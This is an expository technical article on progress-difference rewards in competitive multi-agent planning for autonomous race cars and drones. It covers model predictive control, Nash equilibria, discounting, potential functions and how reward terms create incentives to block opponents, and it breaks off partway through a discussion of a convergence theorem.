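# Progress-difference rewards in competitive multi-agent planning: how they work and what they encourage

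## Races as games between planners

A progress-difference reward scores a vehicle in a race by how far it is ahead of its opponent. A simpler reward would count only the distance the vehicle itself has covered. Engineers write such rewards into planners, the programs that choose the path and speed of self-driving race cars and racing drones. A planner searches for whatever scores best within its rules, so changing the reward can change how closely a car passes another or how much room it leaves in a bend. Working out when that happens takes some control engineering and some game theory.

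### Why researchers study races

A self-driving car can often stay out of trouble on a public road by stopping, but a car that stops in a race loses. Some cars stop too readily even on the road. Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Two-agent Motion Planning Strategies from Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, mention robotaxis that freeze in traffic to avoid a collision. Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues (2026), in *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge*, describe how their team from the Technical University of Munich won a four-car race of full-size driverless cars in Abu Dhabi in 2024. They value racing as a domain "where overly conservative policies are penalized".

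Racers also don't share their plans, so each has to predict what the others will do. Spica, Falanga and colleagues (2018), in *A Real-Time Game Theoretic Planner for Autonomous Two-Player Drone Racing*, point out that drivers on ordinary roads are in much the same position, since a robot car and a human driver can exchange little beyond basic signals. A race track has no lanes, and racers don't indicate before moving across, so Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing*, doubt that racing software can assume the minimum of cooperation that road-driving methods rely on. High speed makes racing harder still. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, flew drones against each other at 22 metres a second, a speed that leaves only milliseconds to react and at which a collision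 can destroy the hardware.

The resemblance to road traffic has a limit. A commuter gains nothing from another driver's delay, and a racer does.

### One car: progress, horizon and terminal value

Liniger and Lygeros use an example in which a red car is slightly ahead of a yellow one, both modelled on the 12-centimetre cars of a laboratory at ETH Zürich. We first consider only the red car.

Red's planner measures how far round the track the car has come as a single number, its progress s. It finds the point on the track's centre line nearest to the car, measures the length of line from the start to that point, and adds a full track length for every completed lap. Being left or right of the line doesn't directly change s, but a car on the inside of a bend makes more progress per metre driven because the inside is shorter. Spica and colleagues show that a car driving d metres inside the centre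 line of a bend of radius R gains 1/(1 − d/R) metres of progress for each metre it drives. A car driving one metre inside the centre line of a bend with a ten-metre radius therefore gains about 1.11 metres per metre driven. Some planners, such as the one for races of up to ten cars described in *SGTP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), measure progress along a precomputed racing line instead.

Racing planners usually plan only a few seconds ahead, using a method called model predictive control. Starting from the car's current position and speed, the planner uses a model of the car to simulate different sequences of steering and throttle commands, then picks the sequence with the highest score. The car carries out only the first command. The planner then measures the car's actual position and speed and plans again. Spica and colleagues repeat this loop 20 times a second.

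The planning horizon is how far into the future the planner simulates. Kim and colleagues use one second. The Munich race car used four seconds, which covers about 280 metres of track at its top speed of about 70 metres a second. With an accurate model, a longer horizon gives better plans but takes more computing, according to *Goal-Conditioned Terminal Value Estimation for Real-time and Multi-task Model Predictive Control* (2024).

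A short horizon has an obvious flaw. If red's planner counts only the progress it will have made one second from now, then arriving at a corner far too fast looks excellent, because the crash falls in the second after. Engineers repair this with a terminal value, a number attached to the last simulated state that stands for everything beyond it. Written out, the planner maximises

r(x_0, u_0) + r(x_1, u_1) + … + r(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + V(x_N),

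where x_k is the state of the car at step k, u_k the command at that step, r the reward for one step and V the terminal value. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, compares this with the chess program AlphaZero, which searches a number of moves ahead and then rates the resulting position with a neural network.

The terminal value can decide a race. Kim and colleagues solved about 1,800 racing situations in advance, each as a full game between two cars over 25 steps, and trained a small network to predict who would end up ahead and by how much. They used that prediction as the terminal value in a planner that looked only 10 steps ahead. For comparison, they gave other cars a plain terminal value, the predicted lead at the end of the horizon. Over 100 different starts, a car with the learned value won every race against a car with the plain value, despite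 having target speeds 10% lower. When the faster car had the learned value and the slower car had the plain one, the faster car won every race, by 8.1 car lengths on average. In these simulations, each car received its rival's actual plan with some noise added, which is more information than real racers have.

Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule that gives a command for every situation, whereas model predictive control computes a new command at each instant. A program drives many times, usually in simulation, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards whatever earned more reward. The drone policies of Geles and colleagues trained for 200 million simulated steps, about 27 hours on one graphics card, against opponents that included earlier versions of themselves. Both methods can use the same reward. The agent that first set superhuman lap times in the Gran Turismo racing simulator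 was rewarded for progress along the centre line and penalised for hitting walls, which *Race to Recovery* (2026) identifies as the same objective that predictive controllers maximise.

Predictive control and reinforcement learning differ in how they handle safety. In *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) note that a predictive controller can guarantee that its plans respect given limits, as far as its model of the world is right, while similar guarantees are hard to get with reinforcement learning.

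### Two cars: best responses and equilibria

With yellow back on the track, red's planner can forecast yellow's path and plan around it, as it would around any moving obstacle. This forecast leaves out yellow's reaction to red. According to *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (2024), planners that predict first and plan afterwards tend to yield, and they miss the strategic manoeuvres of human racers.

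Game theory studies situations in which each player's result depends on every player's choice. Liniger and Lygeros reduce one such situation, between a red car and a yellow car, to a table. Each car can go straight on or swing left. A third path runs off the track, and neither car has reason to take it. Each entry gives red's score and then yellow's, in metres of progress at the end of the horizon. If the cars touch, both score −1.

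| | Yellow goes straight | Yellow swings left |
|---|---|---|
| Red goes straight | −1, −1 | 0.88, 0.81 |
| Red swings left | 0.83, 0.86 | 0.83, 0.81 |

A best response is the plan that scores highest against a given plan of the opponent. If red goes straight, yellow's best response is to swing left, since 0.81 is higher than −1.

In a Nash equilibrium, each plan is a best response to the other, so neither car would gain by changing its plan alone. Red going straight while yellow goes left is one equilibrium, and the reverse is another. Each car scores more in the equilibrium where it goes straight, so if each follows its plan from the one it prefers, they collide. To avoid this, they need to settle on the same equilibrium. Liniger and Lygeros propose a convention, fixed before the race, that the cars use the equilibrium favouring the car in front. The Abu Dhabi competition had a similar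 right-of-way rule. The leading car could follow its own line until the car behind began an overtaking attempt. From then on, the leading car had to leave enough space if the space had been there when the attempt started.

A Stackelberg equilibrium removes the ambiguity by having one player commit first and the other respond. If red commits to going straight, yellow's best response is to go left. If yellow committed first, the outcome would be reversed. The order of commitment matters a lot for blocking, where a car gives up some of its own progress to obstruct its opponent.

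In a zero-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to zero. The game in the table is not zero-sum, most clearly because a collision penalizes both cars. If each car's reward were instead its lead, meaning its own progress minus its opponent's, the rewards would add up to zero in every cell where the cars don't collide. For example, when red goes straight and yellow goes left, red would score 0.07 and yellow −0.07. Lin and Tian (2025) observe in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* that whether racing as a whole is zero-sum depends on the format of the competition.

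A shared constraint depends on both vehicles' plans, unlike the edge of the track, which limits red whatever yellow does. For example, Spica and colleagues require their simulated drones to stay at least 0.8 metres apart, so each drone's choice of path rules out some paths for the other. The equilibrium of such a game is called a generalized Nash equilibrium, in which each player picks its best plan from a set that depends partly on the other player's plan.

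### Solving for both cars in turn

A real planner faces thousands of possible paths and doesn't have time to write out the table, so many planners use iterated best response. Red's planner starts with a guess at yellow's path and finds red's best response. It then holds red's new path fixed, finds yellow's best response, and continues solving for each in turn.

All of this runs on red's own computer, using red's model of how yellow scores its options rather than yellow's actual plan. Spica and colleagues stop after a fixed number of rounds and then solve one last time for their own drone, because an updated forecast of the opponent only helps once the drone's own plan takes account of it. The method is close to ordinary control against a fixed forecast when there are very few rounds, and it comes closer to a full game as rounds are added.

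If the search always found each car's best path, plans that stopped changing would form a Nash equilibrium, because each would be a best response to the other. But a car can pass on the left or on the right, so the search may settle on a locally good path and miss a better one. Spica and colleagues prove the weaker result that settled plans meet the necessary conditions for an equilibrium.

The plans may also never settle. Liniger and Lygeros note that best-response updates can cycle in their small game. If both cars plan to go straight and update at the same time, each switches to swinging left to avoid the other. The way ahead is then clear, so both switch back to going straight. In this game the cycling stops if the cars update one after the other, but then the first guess decides who gives way. Red swings left if the first guess is that yellow will go straight, and goes straight if the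 guess is that yellow will swing left. The starting guess can thus introduce an assumption about how aggressive the opponent is, without that assumption appearing in the reward.

In each round, SGTP updates every car's plan against the plans from the previous round. This update pattern cycles in the small table, but SGTP still stops because it runs a fixed number of rounds and then solves once more for its own car. To plan fast enough for racing, it simulates many candidate paths in parallel on a graphics processor and keeps the best permissible one. The whole calculation takes 0.095 seconds on average.

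### Reward, constraint and aim

The reward is the quantity the planner adds up, such as metres of progress. A constraint rules out a plan regardless of its reward. The designer's aim is a fast and clean race, which the reward and constraints are supposed to produce, but this aim usually appears nowhere in the code. Liniger and Lygeros write that maximising progress in racing is "only a means to an end", and that the real objective is to finish first.

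People confuse the three partly because engineers can express the same concern in more than one way. SGTP, for example, handles the distance between cars in two ways. A candidate path loses points when its predicted distance to an opponent drops below a desired value, and the loss grows with the square of the shortfall. Enough extra progress can outweigh this loss. A separate check discards any candidate that leaves the track or comes closer to another car than a collision threshold, however much progress it makes.

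The Munich planner discards paths that leave the track, turn too tightly, break race control's speed limit or demand clearly more grip than the tyres have. It treats the risk of collision as one of six weighted penalties, on the same scale as straying from the racing line. Liniger and Lygeros enforce even their prohibitions through the score. Their −1 for contact keeps the cars apart because every collision-free path on the track scores above zero, and it would fail if a path with contact could score higher than the alternatives. The three teams have much the same aim but differ in what they forbid and what they only penalize.

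A planner with the right reward and constraints can still fail, because it applies both to a forecast of what other cars will do. In an earlier round of the Abu Dhabi competition, the Munich software predicted that the car ahead would head for the apex of the corner, and planned to follow it through turns 6 and 7. The other car braked earlier than predicted, and the two collided. Before the final, Hoffmann and colleagues ran extensive simulations of overtaking with different interaction settings to avoid a repeat.

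## What the progress-difference reward measures

Suppose red's planner predicts that, at the end of the planning horizon, red will be 64 metres round the track and yellow 61. Red's progress-difference reward is then 3, and yellow's is −3. In symbols, car i racing car j scores

R_i = s_i − s_j,

with both progress values taken at the end of the horizon. The two rewards add up to zero whatever the cars do, because (s_i − s_j) + (s_j − s_i) = 0.

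Kim and colleagues trained their network to predict this quantity. Edward Zhu and Francesco Borrelli's *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach* (2024), on computing racing equilibria, uses it as the term for direct competition between two cars. In *Game-theoretic Objective Space Planning* (2024), Zheng, Zhuang and colleagues use it both as the payoff at the end of their 40-second simulated races and as their measure of how aggressive a driving policy is. They measure restraint separately, by how long the car would take to hit something at its current closing speed.

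### Losses that cancel

If both cars go c metres further, the reward doesn't change, since (s_i + c) − (s_j + c) = s_i − s_j. The same holds if both go c metres less. For example, cars that reach 64 and 61 metres get the same rewards as cars that reach 24 and 21 metres.

Using only the difference in progress is convenient in some ways. The engineer can start counting from any point on the track, and a planner can ignore how far the race has already gone. *Competitor-aware Race Management for Electric Endurance Racing* (de Vries, van den Eshof and colleagues, 2026) relies on a similar property in a simulated 45-lap race between two electric cars. Its model computes the next gap, in seconds, from the current gap and the battery energy each car uses on a lap, without needing the total race time.

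The drawback is that the reward does not penalise a loss the two cars share equally. If they compete for a corner and each comes out 40 metres further back than it would have been, both scores stay the same, as they do after a crash that delays both cars equally. The reward still encourages red to drive fast, because with yellow's progress fixed, each extra metre adds one to red's score. But it does not discourage red from a manoeuvre that sets it back a metre if the manoeuvre also sets yellow back a metre.

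De Vries and colleagues plan a single lap with an objective that mostly rewards finishing in front and gives lap time a small weight. A car that can't gain a place on that lap therefore still drives quickly, which keeps it close enough to attack later.

### How much the opponent's progress counts

The progress-difference reward belongs to a family of rewards of the form

s_i − a·s_j,

where the number a sets how much the opponent's progress counts against the car. With a = 0 the opponent drops out and the result is the own-progress reward. With a = 1 it is the progress-difference reward. With a = −1 the car scores the two cars' combined progress, so both cars have the same reward and the game is cooperative.

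The small game of Liniger and Lygeros shows the difference. These are red's scores, in metres, in the three outcomes without a collision:

| | a = 0 | a = 1 | a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red straight, yellow left | 0.88 | 0.07 | 1.69 |
| Red left, yellow straight | 0.83 | −0.03 | 1.69 |
| Both left | 0.83 | 0.02 | 1.64 |

In the last two rows, red drives the same path and advances 0.83 metres both times. Yellow advances 5 centimetres less when it swings left. This leaves red's score unchanged under the own-progress reward, raises it by 5 centimetres under the progress-difference reward, and lowers it by 5 centimetres under the cooperative reward.

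For any a, the two cars' rewards add up to (1 − a)(s_i + s_j), and if both cars lose c metres, each car's reward falls by (1 − a)c. At a = 0.5, a shared loss of 10 metres lowers each reward by 5. At a = 1, a shared loss leaves both rewards unchanged, and above 1 it raises them.

Engineers have used several of these weights. In *Game-theoretic Energy Management Strategies With Interacting Agents in Formula 1* (2024), each of two cars minimises its own lap time, which is equivalent to a = 0. The paper mentions Social Value Orientation, a model of how much one agent values another's outcome, as a way to add strategic behaviour. Kim and colleagues use a = −1 for two cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights, where the aim is to get both cars through quickly.

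Values between 0 and 1 can arise without anyone writing down an a. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) lists the rewards for racing against opponents in the game Gran Turismo 7. At each step the agent earns its own progress, with weight 1, plus the change in its position relative to each opponent within range. If the second term has weight w and one opponent is in range, the step reward is

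Δs_i + w(Δs_i − Δs_j) = (1 + w)Δs_i − w·Δs_j,

where Δ means the change over one step. Dividing by 1 + w gives a = w/(1 + w). Equal weights would make a one half, and a stays below 1 however large w is, so a shared loss always costs the agent something.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a similar passing reward for GT Sophy, Sony's racing agent. This reward also counts only opponents within a certain distance, so the agent earns nothing more from it by extending its lead over a rival that is out of range.

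### Adding up the gap step by step

A reinforcement-learning agent usually receives its reward in small amounts during the race, because a single payment at the end gives it little to learn from. Let g_t be the car's gap at step t, positive when the car is ahead. The natural step reward is the change in the gap, g_{t+1} − g_t. Over T steps the intermediate terms cancel:

(g_1 − g_0) + (g_2 − g_1) + … + (g_T − g_{T−1}) = g_T − g_0.

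The starting gap g_0 is the same for every plan, so rewarding each change in the gap ranks plans exactly as rewarding the final gap would.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. This keeps the total finite in a task with no fixed end, but the terms no longer cancel. A car that starts level with its rival, gains 1 metre immediately and loses 1.2 metres ten steps later ends up 0.2 metres behind. With γ = 0.95, the manoeuvre still scores 1 − 0.95^10 × 1.2, or about +0.28.

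Over an endless race, the discounted total can be rearranged as

(1 − γ)(g_1 + γ·g_2 + γ²·g_3 + …) − g_0.

The weights on the future gaps add up to 1, so the first part is a weighted average of the gap over the whole future, with the most weight on the next few moments. The car therefore earns reward for getting ahead soon and staying there, and its position at the finish is only a small part of the average. With discounting, the cars' rewards still add up to zero at every step, and a loss of progress they share at the same moment still lowers neither car's reward.

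Kalaria, Maheshwari and Sastry (2024) use a discounted reward of this kind for three simulated cars in *α-RACER*. Each car's reward at each step is the change in its gap to whichever rival is furthest along. The discount factor is 0.99 and a step lasts a tenth of a second, so a change ten seconds in the future is weighted at 37%. They raced their car against pairs of opponents trained with other discount factors, with 99 races per pairing split equally among three starting positions. If all three cars were equally good, theirs would be expected to win 33.

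It won 61 races against opponents with a discount factor of 0.98, which gives a change ten seconds away only 13% of the weight of an immediate one. The manoeuvre above, which takes one second here, scores +0.02 at 0.98 and −0.09 at 0.99, so only the lower discount factor favours this bad trade. Kalaria and colleagues also attribute the result to the opponents' preference for short-term progress.

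Opponents with a discount factor of 0.995 looked further ahead than the car and did better than those at 0.98, but the car still won 52 races. Kalaria and colleagues explain that looking further ahead requires much more data, because the algorithm has to estimate the value of more distant events. The best discount factor therefore depends partly on how many races the engineers can simulate.

A short planning horizon can hurt performance in the same way as a low discount factor. Kalaria and colleagues also raced against opponents that used iterated best response with a two-second horizon, and won 73 of 99 races. In one race, the opponent overtook on the straight, had to brake hard for the next turn, and fell behind again.

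One way to avoid the problem is to set the discount factor to 1, as Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* for agents that choose fuel use, battery use and pit stops lap by lap. But they reward the gap itself on every lap, whereas Kalaria and colleagues reward the change in the gap. An agent that led for 40 laps and lost on the last would keep the reward from those 40 laps. A bonus for winning, about as large as the accumulated lap rewards, counteracts this.

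De Vries and colleagues discount future rewards but change the step reward to γΦ(k+1) − Φ(k), where Φ(k) is a score for the situation at the start of lap k. This is potential-based reward shaping, and the extra γ makes the scores from successive laps cancel again. If Φ were the gap itself, the manoeuvre above would correctly score below zero, at −0.11 with a discount factor of 0.95. Designers normally set Φ to zero at the finish, so that the lap rewards add up to a constant and only the reward for the result can change which strategy is best. De Vries and colleagues use a prediction of the final gap as Φ, compressed with a logarithm so that a 10-second lead counts about three and a half times as much as a 1-second lead.

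The current gap can be a poor guide to who will win a race. In a 45-lap race, the eventual winner sat about half a second behind its opponent, saving energy in the slipstream. It then needed less charging, left the pits 6 seconds ahead and extended its lead to 19.4 seconds. In 1,000 simulated races, the car that started second always won. A planner that scored only the gap at the end of the next lap would have assigned no value to following.

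Zheng and colleagues object to discounting rewards in any contest decided near the end, and give chess and Go as further examples. They give the difference in progress as a single reward at the end, and train their agent to minimise regret, which is how much better its other choices would have done.

### Being ahead and winning

A win-or-lose reward depends only on the finishing order, so second place by a centimetre scores the same as second place by a lap.

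It encourages different risks from the progress-difference reward. Suppose a car is 2 metres behind near the end of a race. The car can drive steadily and be certain to finish 1 metre behind, or try a pass with a 30% chance of finishing 2 metres ahead and a 70% chance of finishing 5 metres behind.

| | Average final gap | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Drive steadily | −1 m | 0% |
| Try the pass | −2.9 m | 30% |

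A car with the progress-difference reward drives steadily, while one with the win-or-lose reward tries the pass. Geles and colleagues saw a human champion take similar risks against their drones, flying more aggressively when behind and often crashing.

A leading car has the opposite incentives. Suppose it can either finish 1 metre ahead for certain or take a risk that gives it a 90% chance of finishing 10 metres ahead and a 10% chance of finishing 1 metre behind. The risk gives a larger average lead, 8.9 metres, so the progress-difference reward favours taking it, while the win-or-lose reward favours the certain win. Which reward produces more cautious driving therefore depends on who is in front.

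Many designers combine the progress-difference reward with a reward for winning. At the finish, de Vries and colleagues give a fixed reward for winning or an equal penalty for losing, and add a multiple of the gap. The mixed reward includes the size of the gap so that the agent can learn during training whether it is moving in the right direction. In the first example, a car with a mixed reward would try the pass if the difference between winning and losing were worth more than about 6.3 metres of gap.

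Fieni and colleagues give stronger reasons against a pure reward for winning. They write that it is too sparse, makes training unstable and leads agents to concentrate on interfering with one another. The last reason is a slightly odd argument for using the gap, since holding up the opponent widens the gap too. Unlike a pure gap-maximiser, each of their agents starts from a fixed policy trained to minimise its own race time and learns only corrections to it. This setup probably does as much as the reward to keep the strategies sensible.

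The game is non-zero-sum by definition, as the paper says, because the winner's bonus has no matching penalty for the loser. But the two agents' rewards always add up to the bonus, whoever wins, so one agent can gain only what the other loses.

Rewarding an agent only for winning can be enough to train it if it has frequent chances to win something. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), a drone earns a reward for passing each gate before its opponent and a bonus for completing a lap first, but no reward for progress. This worked better than a progress reward with overtaking rewards added, especially on courses with obstacles. The drone can earn rewards at many gates during a race, whereas a Formula 1 strategist rewarded only for winning would get one result after dozens of laps.

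A win-or-lose reward doesn't make shared losses count either. If both cars lose 40 metres, the same car still wins.

### More than two cars

With several rivals, "the opponent's progress" is ambiguous. Kalaria and colleagues use the progress of the rival that has made the most. If three cars have progressed 3, 2 and 0 metres, their scores are 1, −1 and −3. These add up to −3, so the game is no longer zero-sum. With three cars, the total is always the last car's progress minus the first car's, so it rises when the gap between them shrinks. The leader can raise its own score by delaying the second car, but not by delaying the third.

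Standard methods for two-player zero-sum games don't cover this case, and Kalaria and colleagues needed to find an equilibrium fast enough for racing, so they used a potential function. This is a single function of all the cars' plans. If one car alone changes its plan, the function changes by exactly as much as that car's own reward. Plans that maximise the function form a Nash equilibrium, because if one car could increase its reward by changing only its own plan, that change would push the function above its maximum. A planner can therefore solve one maximisation problem instead of computing rounds of best responses.

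Direct competition usually rules out an exact potential function. Suppose yellow can attack on either side and red, in front, can defend either side. Red ends up 1 metre ahead if it defends the side yellow attacks, and 1 metre behind otherwise. If red starts on the correct side, yellow gains 2 metres by switching, red gains 2 by following, yellow gains 2 by switching back and red gains 2 by following again. An exact potential function would have to rise by each of these gains, which is impossible because both players are back on their original sides and the total rise would be 8 metres. Kim and colleagues note more broadly that potential-game methods can't describe games whose objectives have zero-sum components.

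Kalaria and colleagues therefore accept a near-potential function. When one car changes its plan, the change in this function matches the change in that car's long-run reward to within an error α. If the chosen plans bring the function within λ of its maximum, one car changing its plan alone can raise the function by at most λ, so that car can gain at most λ + α.

To find such a function, they trained a neural network on 4,000 simulated races of 50 seconds each. Five numbers describe each car's driving, including how fast it follows the racing line and how far it moves over to overtake. The network's error was at most 10% of the range of the long-run rewards, with a median of about 2%.

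In a two-car zero-sum game, an exact potential function exists only if the gap splits into a part that depends only on red's plan and a part that depends only on yellow's, in which case neither car's best plan depends on what the other does. The three-car game isn't zero-sum, so this result doesn't strictly apply, but the small error suggests that in most of the simulated situations a car's best settings depended little on its rivals' settings.

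Another option is to reward a car for the gap between its progress and the average progress of its rivals. The cars at 3, 2 and 0 metres then score 2, 0.5 and −2.5, which add up to zero. This reward weakens the incentive to hinder any one car. In a race of n cars, delaying one of the n − 1 rivals by x metres earns only x/(n − 1). With ten cars, holding a rival up by a metre is worth 11 centimetres, while each metre of the car's own progress is worth a full metre. Most of the benefit of the delay goes to the other eight cars.

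Li and colleagues add up the gaps to all rivals but give closer rivals more weight. The weight is full for a rival alongside, a half at a set distance they call the contest range, and a quarter at three times that distance. Suppose a car has three rivals, one at each of these distances. Delaying the nearest by a metre is then worth 57% as much as a metre of the car's own progress, compared with 33% under the plain average. The weighting therefore restores much of the incentive to hinder a rival who is close.

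Li and colleagues also include in the score a fixed bonus for every rival, ahead or behind, that will be within the contest range at the end of the horizon. A leader that pulls away gains on the first term but can lose this bonus. They want their planner to produce close racing, which rewarding the gap alone would not encourage.

### "Difference rewards" in teams

Progress-difference rewards are distinct from what researchers call difference rewards, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed to work out how much each agent contributed to a team. An agent's difference reward is the team's result minus the result the team would have had without that agent. If three drones search 900 square metres of a field, and two of them would have searched 700 without the third, the third drone's reward is 200. If the third drone only flew over ground that the others had covered, its reward is zero.

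Both rewards subtract something, but they encourage different behaviour. The third drone's reward subtracts what the other two would have searched without it. The drone can't affect that amount, so it can raise its reward only by raising the team's total. A racing car's reward subtracts the opponent's actual progress, so the car can also raise its reward by getting in the opponent's way.

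## When the opponent's progress changes the plan

A car that maximises its lead often drives exactly as it would if it maximised only its own progress. For example, Spica and colleagues define the reward for their racing drones as the difference in progress, then drop the opponent's progress from it because a drone's own commands don't directly change where the opponent ends up.

Suppose red's planner forecasts that yellow will reach 61 metres by the end of the horizon, whatever red does. Red can choose between three plans, which would take it to 64, 63 and 60 metres. The own-progress reward for each plan is the distance red reaches. The progress-difference reward subtracts 61 from each distance, giving 3, 2 and −1, so red picks the first plan under either reward.

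The weight on the opponent's progress makes no difference either. With s_j fixed, s_i − a·s_j is s_i minus a constant. A planner that rewards beating the opponent (a = 1), one that ignores the opponent (a = 0) and one that rewards helping it (a = −1) all choose the same path. A vaguer forecast doesn't change this. If yellow might end up anywhere between 55 and 65 metres, red's average gap is its own progress minus yellow's average progress, which is also a constant.

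The same thing happens in the small game of Liniger and Lygeros. If yellow swings left, red's own-progress score is 0.88 for going straight and 0.83 for swinging left. The corresponding progress-difference scores are 0.07 and 0.02. Going straight is better by 5 centimetres under both rewards. The two rewards rank outcomes differently only when yellow's path differs between those outcomes, and red's planner doesn't choose yellow's path.

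The cancellation depends on subtracting the opponent's progress directly. With a bonus for finishing in front, the forecast matters even though it is fixed. If yellow is forecast to reach 61 metres, the plans that reach 64 and 63 metres earn the bonus and the plan that reaches 60 doesn't. Liniger and Lygeros use a bonus of this kind to make blocking worthwhile.

The reward in Li and colleagues' planner counts the gap to each rival and gives close rivals more weight, but the incentive this creates to hinder rivals does not affect the planner's choice of path. The planner holds each rival's predicted path fixed while it scores its own candidate paths, and it sets the weights from the current gaps. The term therefore amounts to the car's own progress multiplied by a number that is larger when rivals are near.

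Li and colleagues use a separate, hand-written term to encourage blocking. A car 1 to 8 metres ahead of a rival earns more the closer its sideways position is to the rival's predicted position over the last 30% of the horizon. In one of their simulated races, a leading car left the racing line to defend its place, then drifted back when holding the blocking position was no longer worthwhile.

### Equilibrium plans and better forecasts

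If the plans are fixed sequences of commands, the opponent's progress still cancels out in a Nash equilibrium, even though the planner works out both cars' paths together. In a Nash equilibrium, each car's plan is a best response to the other's plan held fixed, so the opponent's progress is the same whichever plan the car chooses.

In the racing game in *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach*, each car's cost includes the opponent's final progress, with an adjustable weight. To test for an equilibrium, the solver checks whether a small change in a car's own commands would lower that car's cost. The opponent's progress depends only on the opponent's commands, so its derivative with respect to the car's own commands is zero, and the equilibrium conditions are the same at any weight.

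In *Does bilevel optimization result in more competitive racing behavior?*, Cinar and Laine (2024) reward cars for relative speed. They write that blocking can't emerge from static Nash play because neither player can reason about how its actions will change the other's.

An equilibrium planner can still win races, because it forecasts better. In *Strategizing at Speed*, Papuc, Peters and colleagues (2026) raced two drone planners with the same cost function, which included a term for speed relative to the opponent. One planner assumed that the opponent would keep its present velocity, and the other solved for an equilibrium. Each pair of planners flew 120 simulated races, swapping starting positions, and the winner was the drone that spent more time in front. When the simulation paused to let both planners finish computing, the equilibrium planner won every race and its opponent never overtook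 it.

The reward for relative speed can't explain the equilibrium planner's advantage. The rules of these races made the drone behind solely responsible for avoiding a collision, so the leading drone's cost had no collision term. Its only term involving the opponent was the relative speed, which cancels. In theory, both planners should therefore have flown the same way when in front. The advantage must have come from following and overtaking, where a good forecast of the leader's path helps.

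The equilibrium planner's advantage depended on having time to compute. It took about 60 milliseconds on average, but sometimes more than two seconds. When the simulation no longer paused for it to finish, it still dominated with attackers limited to 2 metres a second. At 3 metres a second it lost this advantage, because the drone sometimes ran out of valid commands and drifted off the track. Even then, Papuc and colleagues found that it planned safer overtakes than the constant-velocity planner, which caused many more collisions. They also trained a network to approximate the equilibrium in 3.5 milliseconds, and it beat both planners at the higher speed.

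### Putting a price on getting in the way

Spica and colleagues wanted their drones to take account of the opponent's progress, so they needed a way for one drone to affect the other's progress. Because both drones must stay at least 0.8 metres apart, red can make yellow's best available path worse by taking up space, although it can't steer yellow directly.

The first step is to replace yellow's forecast progress with the furthest yellow could get, given red's plan. If θ_i is red's plan and s_j*(θ_i) is yellow's best achievable progress against it, red maximises

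s_i(θ_i) − α·s_j*(θ_i).

The weight α has the same role as a in s_i − a·s_j. Yellow's progress now depends on red's plan, so it no longer cancels when red compares its plans.

Computing s_j* exactly would require solving yellow's planning problem again for every path red considers. Spica and colleagues instead solve it once, for the current guess at red's plan, and estimate how the answer would change if red's plan changed slightly.

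The estimate uses a Lagrange multiplier, a number that a solver computes for each constraint along with the best plan. It measures how much further yellow could get per unit of relaxation if the constraint were relaxed slightly. Suppose yellow's best path runs right along the 0.8-metre limit. If relaxing the limit by one centimetre would let yellow finish half a centimetre further on, the multiplier μ is 0.5. If yellow's best path passes two metres from red, relaxing the limit gains yellow nothing and μ is zero.

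The calculation is short if yellow's plan is a single number x and red's position a single number c. Write the binding limit as γ(x, c) = 0, and let x*(c) be yellow's best plan when red is at c. Yellow's best progress then changes with red's position at the rate

ds*/dc = (ds/dx)·(dx*/dc).

At yellow's best plan, any further progress would push against the limit, and the multiplier is the rate of exchange between the two:

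ds/dx = μ·(∂γ/∂x).

The limit must also still hold after red moves and yellow adjusts:

(∂γ/∂x)·(dx*/dc) + ∂γ/∂c = 0.

Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives

ds*/dc = −μ·(∂γ/∂c).

The term dx*/dc has disappeared, so red's planner needs only the multiplier and the effect of red's own movement on the limit. It doesn't need to compute how yellow's path would change. The result assumes that small changes in red's plan leave the same limits binding.

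For two drones, γ is 0.8 metres minus the distance between them. If red moves one centimetre straight towards yellow, γ rises by one centimetre and yellow's best progress falls by μ centimetres. Adding up the effect over every step k of the horizon, red's planner maximises

s_i + α·Σ_k μ_k·(β_k · p_k),

where p_k is red's position at step k, β_k is an arrow of length one pointing from red to yellow's predicted position, and β_k · p_k measures how far red has moved in that direction. The new term rewards red for moving towards yellow, but only at steps where the distance limit is holding yellow back.

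At the last step of the horizon on a straight, with yellow alongside, red gains one metre of progress for each metre it moves forwards and the equivalent of αμ metres for each metre it moves sideways towards yellow. If α is 0.8 and μ is 0.5, a metre sideways is worth 40 centimetres of progress. If αμ is above 1, red gains more by moving sideways than by moving forwards. If yellow is directly behind and close enough for the limit to bind, the αμ term rewards moving backwards, so red gains by slowing down when αμ is above 1. Spica and colleagues therefore describe α as an "aggressiveness factor".

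When no distance limit binds, every μ is zero, so the extra term is also zero and each drone plans as if it were alone, whatever the value of α. In this planner, the progress-difference reward therefore changes behaviour only when the drones are close to each other.

The estimate is also local. If the planner expects yellow to pass two metres clear of red, μ is zero, and the calculation doesn't show that moving a metre and a half across would close the gap. The planner can therefore exploit an obstruction it already predicts, but it doesn't search for new ones.

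The new term rewards the red drone for every centimetre it moves towards its opponent. The drone stops 0.8 metres away only because its own constraint prevents it from going closer.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Spica and colleagues proved that the drones' plans, if they settle, meet the necessary conditions for a Nash equilibrium. They did not prove that the plans will settle, or that each drone's settled plan is its best overall.

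The theorem also limits α. Suppose the distance limit holds back both drones, with multiplier μ_1 for red and μ_2 for yellow. In red's plan, the limit pushes red away from yellow with strength μ_1 and the new term pulls red back with strength αμ_2. In a Nash equilibrium of the original game the limit can only push, so the proof needs the push to win for both drones:

μ_1 > αμ_2 and μ_2 > αμ_1.

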